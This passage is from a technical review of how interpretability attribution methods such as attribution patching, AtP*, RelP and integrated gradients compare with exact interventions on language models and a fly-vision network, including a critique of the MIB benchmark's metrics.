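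A component with 1,000 activation values has a Hessian with a million entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which software can compute by differentiating the single number ∇M · δ. On Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt and the one-step correction took 2.2 seconds.

These times depend on handling all the components together, which changes the quantity being estimated. Zhang and Wang describe calculating one joint product and reading off each component's part, which includes its interactions with every other component that changes. Consider f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) again, with zeros as the replacement values. Patching x₁ alone changes the output by −6, and attribution patching estimates exactly that. The joint product adds ½ · (−2) · (−3) = 3, so the estimate becomes −3.

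Excluding the interactions between components generally requires a separate product for each component, and each product takes two backward passes. Patching a component exactly takes only one forward pass. The correction therefore saves computation only if several components share a product, but a shared product includes their interactions again.

### Tests on language models

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

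The model performs three kinds of task. In indirect object identification, it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the contrasting prompt swaps the names. The other two are factual completion and the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence about a war that lasted from one year to a later one. For both, the contrasting prompt replaces one token with a random one. In all three tasks, the output is the log probability of the correct next token.

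A correction that needs less compute would use only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole network's output. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Most of the relevant curvature arises in the layers after the neuron. Correcting the estimates with local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

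They also checked the limit on the leftover error, estimating L₃ from three points on each path. The limit held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures don't contradict the theorem, because three points can only underestimate L₃. The limit was also loose, with a median of 3.4 times the actual leftover error in GPT-2 Small and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B.

The main accuracy measure is the mean absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for six of the 14 combinations of model and task.

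| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
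| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. The exception was indirect object identification on Pythia-410M, where the shifts were so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error below its uncorrected level.

Zhang and Wang's headline result is a 72% to 90% reduction in error for attention heads. This matches the drop in their median error over all heads, which fell from 4.1% to 1.1% on Pythia-410M, for example, although they describe it as a reduction in the top-five error. Most heads already have small errors, so the table is a better guide for finding the most important heads. For neurons, the reduction was 56% to 67% when the patch came before the activation function and only 2% to 7% when it came after, where attribution patching was already accurate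 to within about 6%.

The integrated gradients in the table are computed by moving one head's activation at a time from a to a′. With enough steps, the result should equal the exact effect of the patch. But on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, and on the factual tasks it stayed between 32% and 64%. If curvature were the only source of error, more steps should have reduced it, so some of the remaining error probably has another source.

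With compute equalized at ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction and integrated gradients tied on seven of nine tasks. The correction did better on the other two by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, though the smaller difference (p = 0.041) is weak evidence given nine comparisons. Zhang and Wang also report that the five-step correction beat 35-step integrated gradients on Pythia-410M with less than a third of the compute. But 10-step integrated gradients had a lower error than either.

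Zhang and Wang estimate that 10-step integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction on their larger models. The 25-day estimate assumes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, ten for each of 1,024 heads. Patching all the heads exactly would take only about 1,024 forward passes, so integrated gradients applied to one head at a time is a poor baseline for judging how much computation the correction saves at larger scale.

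### Which heads belong in the circuit

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, the small set of components that carries out a task, so the right components need to rank near the top. In GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest effect on indirect object identification, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

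This head has a reliability score of 1.32, a clear sign that the original estimate is wrong. The actual error is even larger than the score suggests, at 3.4 times the estimate, and the quadratic term accounts for less than half of it.

On this task, 19 of attribution patching's top 20 heads are also in the true top 20. The correction raises this to all 20 but barely changes the ranking of all 144 heads. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching finds 70.1% of the true top five heads, averaged over prompts. This rises to 72.5% with one correction step, 73.0% with integrated gradients and 83.2% with five correction steps.

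### Screen-Flag-Fix

Zhang and Wang combine the score and the correction in a procedure they call Screen-Flag-Fix:

1. Run attribution patching on every component.
2. Calculate R for each component and flag those at or above a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Flag any component whose estimate is exactly zero.
3. Add the quadratic term to the flagged estimates, in several steps if the shift is large, and keep the other estimates as they are.

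On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with a reported 28% of the computation. This saving is doubtful because R contains δᵀHδ, and the correction is half of δᵀHδ. Anyone who has calculated R for every component has already calculated all the corrections and might as well apply them. The procedure could still save computation if someone estimated R on a few prompts and reused the flags on many others.

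The score catches most bad estimates but raises many false alarms. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The score worked much better after Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest shifts or the smallest true effects.

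A component like the one in the ReLU example is flagged because its estimate is zero, but the one-step fix adds nothing to that estimate. The obvious remedy is an exact patch. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses a few exact patches to learn corrections for unmeasured components.

### Repairs for particular kinds of error

AtP\*, the method from Kramár and colleagues, addresses two situations in which attribution patching gives a low score to an important component. The first arises in attention heads, which compare "queries" and "keys" from different positions and convert the results into attention weights that add up to 1. If one weight is close to 1, a small change to a query hardly affects it, so the gradient is nearly zero, but a full patch may move the attention somewhere else. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly after the patch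 and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

The second situation is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* calculates an estimate with the gradient blocked through each layer in turn, then averages the absolute values. This takes an extra backward pass per layer. In an example on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention fix. Kramár and colleagues then patch components exactly in order of their scores, highest first, which removes false positives.

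Zhang and Wang report that their correction is more accurate than AtP\*. On Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\* and 1.0% with the correction. But they wrote their own version of AtP\*, and their description of its cancellation fix differs from the original. They also measured the outputs of heads, whereas AtP\*'s attention fix is for queries and keys. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate AtP\* is in its intended use.

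Integrating gradients along the patch is a general way to handle curvature. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes a common version, EAP-IG, which approximates the integral with T steps between the two prompts. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/T², rather than 1/T at the endpoints. For a², multiplying the midpoint gradient by the change in a gives the right answer, 4 · 2 = 8, without second derivatives.

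EAP-IG changes all components together, so it needs only T passes to score the whole model. But each score then measures a component's share of the joint change, which is the 3 rather than the 6 in the product example. Zhang and Wang compared EAP-IG with their five-step correction, which is calculated separately for each edge. They used MIB, a benchmark that tests how well the highest-scoring edges reproduce a model's behaviour. The correction did better on both of MIB's measures in five of six settings. EAP-IG did better on both in the sixth, indirect object identification on Gemma-2-2B.

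### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method that passes a prediction backwards through a network by fixed rules. These rules treat some quantities as constants when calculating the gradient, such as the divisor in layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers. The resulting method, relevance patching, keeps the formula of attribution patching and takes the same amount of compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as using a replacement model with the same outputs and a modified backward pass.

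RelP and attribution patching give different estimates for GELU, a common activation function that multiplies its input a by Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. At a = 1, GELU's value is 0.84 and its gradient is 1.08. RelP treats Φ(a) as a constant, so it uses 0.84 in place of the gradient. If the patch moves a from 1 to 0, the true change is −0.84, which RelP estimates correctly, while attribution patching gives −1.08. For a very small patch, however, the gradient is accurate and RelP is not. Because RelP isn't guaranteed to become exact as the shift shrinks, the support for using it is empirical.

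Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. Each cell below gives attribution patching's correlation with activation patching, followed by RelP's.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
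| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where layer normalisation makes the ordinary gradient a poor estimate of the effect. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, which is a reason for caution. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

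Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found with 10-step integrated gradients, and finding them took much less computation. The main inconvenience is having to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

### A return to exact patching

Sometimes researchers decide that the approximations aren't good enough. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models make mistakes with closing parentheses. For example, a model should produce three closing parentheses after "print(str(str(454". They wanted to find a circuit for each number of closing parentheses in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

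In preliminary work, they tried edge attribution patching and similar methods, but the resulting circuits did not reproduce the models' behaviour well enough, so they returned to exact activation patching. To limit computation, they patched only the attention heads and kept every MLP in the circuit.

Rai and colleagues mention this in an appendix and give no scores for the failed attempts, so we can't tell how much of the problem was Taylor error. A circuit can also fail because its components interact, even if each score is accurate. And keeping all the MLPs makes it easier for a circuit to reproduce the model. Their experience is still a good reason to run a circuit found with gradients before drawing conclusions from it.

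## Attributions scored against known or measured effects

Researchers score an attribution by comparing it with a right answer. They can get that answer by intervening on every part of a trained model and measuring the effects, or by building a model whose mechanism they already know. Measured effects are available for ordinary models, but they depend on the choice of intervention. Building in a known mechanism avoids that problem, though the resulting model may be unlike the models people want to explain.

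### Sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small

Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects in GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder at layer 7 with 32,768 features, each meant to be interpretable on its own. They trained two sentiment probes on the features at the last token of each sentence. The linear probe was right about 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network that uses 116 of the features, was right about 74% of the time.

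They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, all measured from an average baseline. Then they raised each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 at the last token and recorded the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

On the network probe, the three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but much lower ones with the measured effects. In this table, "size" compares the rankings without sign, and "direction" compares them with sign.

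| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, network probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| All three methods, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the values of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 are distinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed also repeated the experiment on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 tests was significant after correction. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because with 20 features the uncertainty on a rank correlation covers most of the range from −1 to 1. The average over the ten draws for SHAP on the linear probe was again 0.26, so the relationship is probably real but weak.

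Sampling noise explains the correlations for direction more simply than unfaithful attribution does. Each score in the table is an average over 2,000 sentences. On the linear probe, a feature's SHAP value for one sentence is the feature's weight times the difference between its value in that sentence and its average over 100 background sentences. Averaging this over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset leaves the weight times the difference between two sample averages, which is mostly noise. If the weight is 2 and the feature averages 0.48 over the 2,000 sentences and 0.50 over the background sentences, the score is −0.04, even though raising the feature always raises the probe's output. The sign of such a score is therefore close to random. The probe's weights aren't affected by this averaging, and they predicted direction best.

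Low correlations can also arise because the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's logits. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. SHAP values for a linear model are exact, so inaccurate attributions can't explain the correlation of 0.26 on the linear probe. It reflects the difference in targets, the averaging and the noise in the readout. To separate inaccurate attribution from the difference in targets, one experiment could change the same features and measure the probe's output, and another could compute attributions for GPT-2's logit difference directly.

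The correlation also depends on where the intervention is applied. When Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature at every token instead of only the last one, SHAP's correlation on the network probe fell from 0.28 to 0.21 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The attributions describe only the last token, so they were not meant to predict the effect of the wider intervention.

### Inactive features and missing words

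Averages over thousands of sentences may hide what happens in individual sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore ablated, in each of 100 sentences, the features with the highest SHAP values for that sentence and those with the highest average values. On the linear probe, the sentence's own values had a mean correlation of 0.41 with the size of the ablation effects, compared with −0.27 for the average values, and did better in all 100 sentences.

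Most of this advantage disappeared when the comparison covered only active features. Only about 23 of the 116 features are active in a typical sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so a score that merely reveals which features are active will correlate with the effects. With inactive features excluded, the correlations with effect size were 0.20 for the sentence's own scores and 0.29 for the averages on the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.37 on the network probe. The sentence's own scores still predicted direction better than the averages did, with correlations of 0.14 against −0.31 on the linear probe and 0.09 against −0.44 on the network probe, but they predicted it poorly.

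A low correlation on natural text might also mean that the test is insensitive. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed built 100 pairs of sentences that differ by a known edit. Some edits delete the only sentiment word in a sentence, and others append a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the readout works, though not very well.

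The test was whether attribution scores could pick out the features whose activation had changed. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen feature that changed scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each by too little to detect.

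I doubt the asymmetry is as general as it looks. The average SHAP scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792 on insertions. Every insertion adds the same kind of clause, so mostly the same features probably change each time, and a fixed list can find them. The inserted word also sits next to the last token, where the attributions are computed, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. I would conclude only that a low score for every feature doesn't show that a missing word had no effect.

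### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared popular explanation methods on tabular, text and image data and found that they often ranked features differently. The practitioners they questioned had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and relied on rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method. Agreement among several methods does not by itself make a feature safe to trust.

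On the linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had a rank correlation of exactly 1 with each other, but their correlation with the direction of the measured effects was −0.05. All three formulas reduce to the same expression when the model is linear, so their agreement adds no evidence that the attributions are correct.

The three methods use different formulas on the network probe, but they share the probe, the background sentences and the features. If the probe relies on something that GPT-2 ignores, it will appear in all three sets of attributions. Agreement between methods is informative only to the extent that they could have made errors independently.

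Disagreement between two methods limits how accurate they can both be. If two rankings each have a correlation of r with the true ranking, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1, so two methods that correlate at only 0.42 can't both have a correlation above about 0.84 with the truth. But agreement doesn't guarantee any accuracy, because two rankings that correlate at 0.80, or even at 1, can both be unrelated to the truth.

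### Measuring every connection in a fly-vision model

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports a comparison without the mismatch between probe and model. The model is flyvis, a neural network that estimates motion in video, with wiring taken from the fruit fly's brain. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. All the contacts from one type to another share a single trained strength, which leaves 604 connection classes (hereafter "connections"), few enough to intervene on every one.

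Dhawan used ten of the 50 released trained versions of flyvis. A connection's effect is the share of the model's response that disappears when Dhawan replaces the connection's current with something else. The two responses are the motion the model signals for drifting stripes and the reversed motion it signals when the stripes also swap light and dark.

Dhawan compared three main replacement values: zero, the connection's average current on other videos, and its current on the video for the other response. For gradient scores, the choice changes the formula. Let w be the connection's strength, M the response, x the input to the receiving neurons and r the replacement current. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of zeroing the connection as

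w · ∂M/∂w

and the effect of replacing its current with r as

w · ∂M/∂w − r · ∂M/∂x

Suppose connection A carries a current of 5 on the test video and 4 on average, while B carries 3 on the test video and 0 on average. If each unit of current adds 2 to the response, zeroing A lowers the response by 10 and zeroing B lowers it by 6. Replacing each current with its average lowers the response by 2 for A and 6 for B. A ranking computed for one intervention can therefore be in the wrong order for the other, even when the gradients are exact.

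The table compares scores built for zeroing with scores built for the average replacement. The correlations cover all 604 connections and are averages over the ten models and both responses. AUROC measures how well a score separates the 20 connections with the largest true effects from the rest.

| Method | Score assumes | Intervention uses | Rank correlation | AUROC | True top 20 found in its own top 20 |
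|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 10.0 |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | average | 0.13 | 0.93 | 9.7 |
| Edge attribution patching | average | average | 0.87 | 0.97 | 13.1 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.70 | 0.94 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | average | 0.06 | 0.92 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | average | average | 0.48 | 0.95 | 10.1 |

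Matching the replacement value raised the correlation for edge attribution patching from 0.126 to 0.872. Without the match, someone could easily have concluded that the method fails. Matching also raised the correlation from 0.132 to 0.783 when Dhawan kept only the connections in the true top 100 for each response, so the gain isn't limited to connections that barely matter.

AUROC barely changed, because a connection with a very large effect usually has one under any replacement value. Dhawan had predicted AUROCs of at most 0.75 for the reversed response in most models, but they averaged 0.94 to 0.95. Mismatched scores were still worse at finding the most important connections, recovering about 10 of the true top 20, compared with 13 for matched scores. They are good enough for making a long list of candidates but poor for estimating how much each connection matters.

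Integrated gradients did worse than a single gradient in nearly every comparison, although the method is designed to handle curvature. The likely reason is that Dhawan's version scales all 604 connections together, while the interventions replace one at a time. Like EAP-IG, it therefore measures each connection's share of a joint change, so its estimand differs from that of the interventions even though the replacement value is the same.

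These results come from one architecture and two responses. In six of the ten models, the reversed response was only about 2% of the ordinary response or less, so effects expressed as a share of the reversed response are unstable. The experiment is valuable because it ranks every connection in a trained network, so nobody had to decide in advance where the mechanism was.

### Averages that give away the answer

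Dhawan also tried a fourth replacement value, the connection's average current on the same video as the test. This removes all variation over time, but the average differs between videos, so it still carries information about which way the stripes are moving. Replacing the current in hundreds of connections with their averages therefore puts some of that information back into the network.

The problem became obvious in a search for small circuits. Dhawan kept a few connections, replaced the rest with their averages over the same video, and counted how many of eight test clips the model still handled as before. In 16 of 20 searches, about five connections were enough for the model to handle six of the clips as before. Only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the fly's photoreceptors to the output, so the other 13 couldn't have passed on any information about the video.

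The leak also affected a conclusion about which connections the attributions miss. With same-video averages, most of the important connections they missed were inhibitory, which suggested a systematic weakness. With averages from other videos, 44% to 50% of the missed connections were inhibitory, about the same share as among important connections in general. The other videos showed motion in three directions, none of them the one under test, but they used the same kinds of stripes, so a weaker leak remains possible.

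### From single connections to a circuit

Even a perfect ranking of connections by their individual effects did not produce a small circuit. Dhawan ranked the connections by their measured effects, kept the top ones and set the others to zero. The model needed a median of 320 of its 604 connections to handle six of the eight clips. Ranking by integrated gradients also required 320, and ranking by edge attribution patching required all 604. A search that tried combinations directly found no set of up to 60 connections that worked in any of the ten models.

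Errors in the attributions don't fully explain this, since the exact ranking did no better than integrated gradients. Each single effect is the result of changing one connection while the other 603 work normally. Once hundreds are removed, the remaining connections receive different inputs, and their effects may change.

The result also depends on the unit of analysis. Dhawan searched for whole cell types that preserve the tuning of the model's main motion-detecting cells, which is easier to preserve than the full output. Starting from a core of 21 types, the search succeeded in 25 of 50 models, after adding a median of seven types. Dhawan then removed individual connections in six of the successful models and found that 13 to 31 of the added connections were enough, together with the 184 in the core. But the test did not limit the strength of the response. When Dhawan required it to stay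 between half and twice its normal level, only two of the six cell-type sets still passed.

Results also differed between models trained in the same way. With the motion-detecting cells silenced, 40 models handled at most two of the eight clips, but two others still handled six. A circuit found in one trained network may therefore be specific to that network rather than a property of the architecture or the task.

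### Circuits built into a model

Nobody knows the whole mechanism in flyvis or GPT-2, so researchers can't use single effects to check whether they have found all of it. Lindner and colleagues removed this uncertainty in 2023 with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The programmer knows which components carry out each step and which do nothing. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method could do well on them and fail on trained models.

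For InterpBench (2024), Gupta and colleagues trained transformers by gradient descent to follow a chosen circuit, penalising any influence from components outside it. The weights are closer to those of an ordinary model, but the circuit is still known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to test explanations of what each component does, which a list of important components doesn't provide.

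Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, trained a model of this kind to perform indirect object identification. They then measured how well different methods separate the edges in the circuit from the others:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, internal activations | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 |
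| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching of each edge | 0.28 |

The exact intervention did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, or that the effects of single edges don't predict the effects of removing many. Using too few examples doesn't seem enough to explain the result, because noise should pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it. Something may be systematically lowering the rank of the circuit's edges. For instance, ranking by signed effect would put edges that lower the output at the bottom, even if they belong to the circuit.

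The result is also a problem for the gradient methods, because edge attribution patching is supposed to estimate the exact effect of patching an edge. If 0.28 is the correct score for the exact effects, then the estimates scored 0.73 because they differed from those effects. This is a good reason to treat whether a score predicts an intervention's effect as a separate question from whether it identifies the components that someone built in. Answering the second question requires a planted circuit, and one small model is not enough to settle it.

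### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of the benchmark uses ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, with no known circuit. Mueller and colleagues rank the components or edges by a method's scores, keep the top share, and patch everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

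where m is the logit difference between the correct answers to the two prompts, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything patched. A circuit that behaves like the full model has f = 1.

They calculate f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the model and summarise the results with two metrics. The performance ratio is the area under the curve of f, so higher is better. The model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A method whose circuits match the full model at every size has a ratio of 1 and a distance of 0. If its circuits produce twice the full model's logit difference at every size, the ratio is 2 and the distance is 1. Circuits can therefore get a higher ratio by doing the task better than the model they are supposed to explain. The ratio may be useful for finding components that help with a task, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

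In the original results, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients along the inputs did best overall. Exact patching of single edges was again inconsistent. On indirect object identification, it had the best distance of any method in GPT-2 Small (0.02), but its distance in Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, compared with 0.72 for random scores.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes new entries from later that year. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the performance ratio for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small from 1.85 to 2.43. Averaging can cancel the methods' independent errors, but this increase doesn't show that it did, since a ratio of 2.43 is further from the full model than 1.85. Another team resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave distances of 0.01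 to 0.08 in eight of the nine settings with reported results. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported a much larger jump, to an average ratio of 5.6 on the public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The method uses gradient descent to learn an order in which to keep components, rather than scoring them one at a time, so that circuits of every size perform the task well. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favor the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does. The paper points out that the ratio has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. A random order scores about 0.25 simply because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

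Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared these circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns a ranking by patching sets of components together. On 12 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka attribution had the higher performance ratio, mostly because its circuits overshot. When they instead scored each combination as 1 minus the model distance, which penalizes overshooting, JuntaLearner totaled 9.1 out of 12 and Matryoshka attribution totaled 1.0.

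Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared exact patching with its gradient estimates in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five tasks each. They ranked only attention heads and tested the rankings by three measures: the loss from removing the top heads, what remained after keeping only the top heads, and that loss minus the average damage to other tasks. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits, and the best possible score is 1.

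| Ranking of heads | Remove the top heads | Keep only the top heads | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Exact patching beat both gradient estimates on all three tests, and adding integrated gradients made the estimates worse, contrary to the benchmark's original results for edges. JuntaLearner's lead of 0.01 means little, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same five tasks. When they ranked heads by absolute effect instead of signed effect, exact patching fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on the removal test, and edge attribution patching from 0.56 to 0.39. An absolute ranking mixes heads that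 support the right answer with heads that oppose it.

Matryoshka attribution did relatively well at keeping a behaviour but badly at removing it selectively. This matches its training, which patches everything outside the circuit, whereas JuntaLearner's training patches the circuit itself. The heads that can produce a behaviour need not be the ones whose removal stops it, especially if the model has other components that can take over. These tests are the only ones here that measure what a chosen set of components does together in a large model. They can't show whether any individual score is correct, because a useful circuit can include idle components and a bad score can still fall on the right side of the cut-off.

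### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data to test whether attributions reveal that a classifier relies on something it should ignore. For example, they might insert a meaningless word into many of the positive reviews in a training set, train a classifier, and confirm that adding the word to a negative review changes the prediction. An attribution method should then give the word a high score. Researchers run similar tests on graphs by planting small subgraphs.

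In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods on text classifiers with known shortcuts. Some of the most popular configurations did badly at finding even the simplest shortcuts. The researchers recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model, because a method that succeeds on one may fail on another.

A high score for the planted word is only useful if someone notices it. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations of image classifiers in the realistic case where the user doesn't know which shortcut to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see in a heatmap, such as a blurred background. A benchmark that checks the score at a known location would miss this problem.

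Planted shortcuts are more practical than compiled circuits because the classifier can be an ordinary one, trained as usual. But the researcher knows the right answer for only one feature, the shortcut. If the attribution also gives credit to the word "excellent", it may be wrong, or the classifier may use that word too. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods sometimes indicated reliance on a shortcut in classifiers that didn't use it. Catching this error requires training a second classifier without the shortcut and checking that the method gives the same feature a score near zero.

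## When the intervention is the misleading evidence

Scoring attributions against the measured effects of interventions assumes that those effects are a good guide to how the model works. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* calls such interventions the gold standard. An exact intervention shows what the changed model does, but most people who run one want to know how the unchanged model works. The changed model can work differently if another part takes over the function of the removed one, or if the intervention puts the model in a state that it never reaches by itself.

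### Backups and joint requirements

The first problem appears even with two inputs. The models max(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) both output 1 at (1, 1), and the baseline for each input is 0.

| Model | Loss from removing x₁ | Loss from removing both | Output with x₁ alone | Shapley value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The results for x₂ are the same. Anyone who removes one input at a time will conclude that max uses neither input, although removing both eliminates the whole output. For min, the effects of removing each input alone add up to twice the output, as they did for x₁·x₂.

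The Shapley value averages the output with x₁ alone and the loss from removing x₁, so x₁ gets ½ in both models. The score correctly shows that x₁ matters in both, but not whether it is a backup or a requirement.

Mothilal and colleagues describe this difference with two notions of cause from Joseph Halpern. A feature is a but-for cause if changing it alone changes the prediction. Neither input of max is a but-for cause at (1, 1). A feature is an actual cause if changing it changes the prediction after some of the other features have also been changed. Both inputs of max qualify, because changing either one changes the output once the other is set to 0.

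They use necessity and sufficiency to relate attributions to counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an input that flip the prediction. In their account, counterfactual explanations show which features are necessary, while LIME and SHAP mostly show which are sufficient. If the inputs are binary and all four combinations are equally likely, x₁ = 1 has necessity ½ and sufficiency 1 in max, and necessity 1 and sufficiency ½ in min. The account is too simple for Shapley values, though, because in this example they give equal weight to adding a feature and to removing it.

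The differences are large on real data. Mothilal and colleagues ranked features by how often they changed in a set of counterfactual explanations. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, this ranking had a correlation below 0.25 with LIME and SHAP. The top two features in the counterfactual ranking were 13th and 18th in LIME's. Part of the disagreement arises because the software that generated the counterfactuals deliberately varies which features it changes. Mothilal and colleagues also held LIME's or SHAP's top feature fixed and tried to flip the prediction by changing the others. This nearly always worked on the credit data and on a dataset of incomes, so the top feature was rarely sufficient for the prediction. A low sufficiency score doesn't mean the attribution was wrong, since x₁ isn't sufficient in min either.

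### Self-repair in language models

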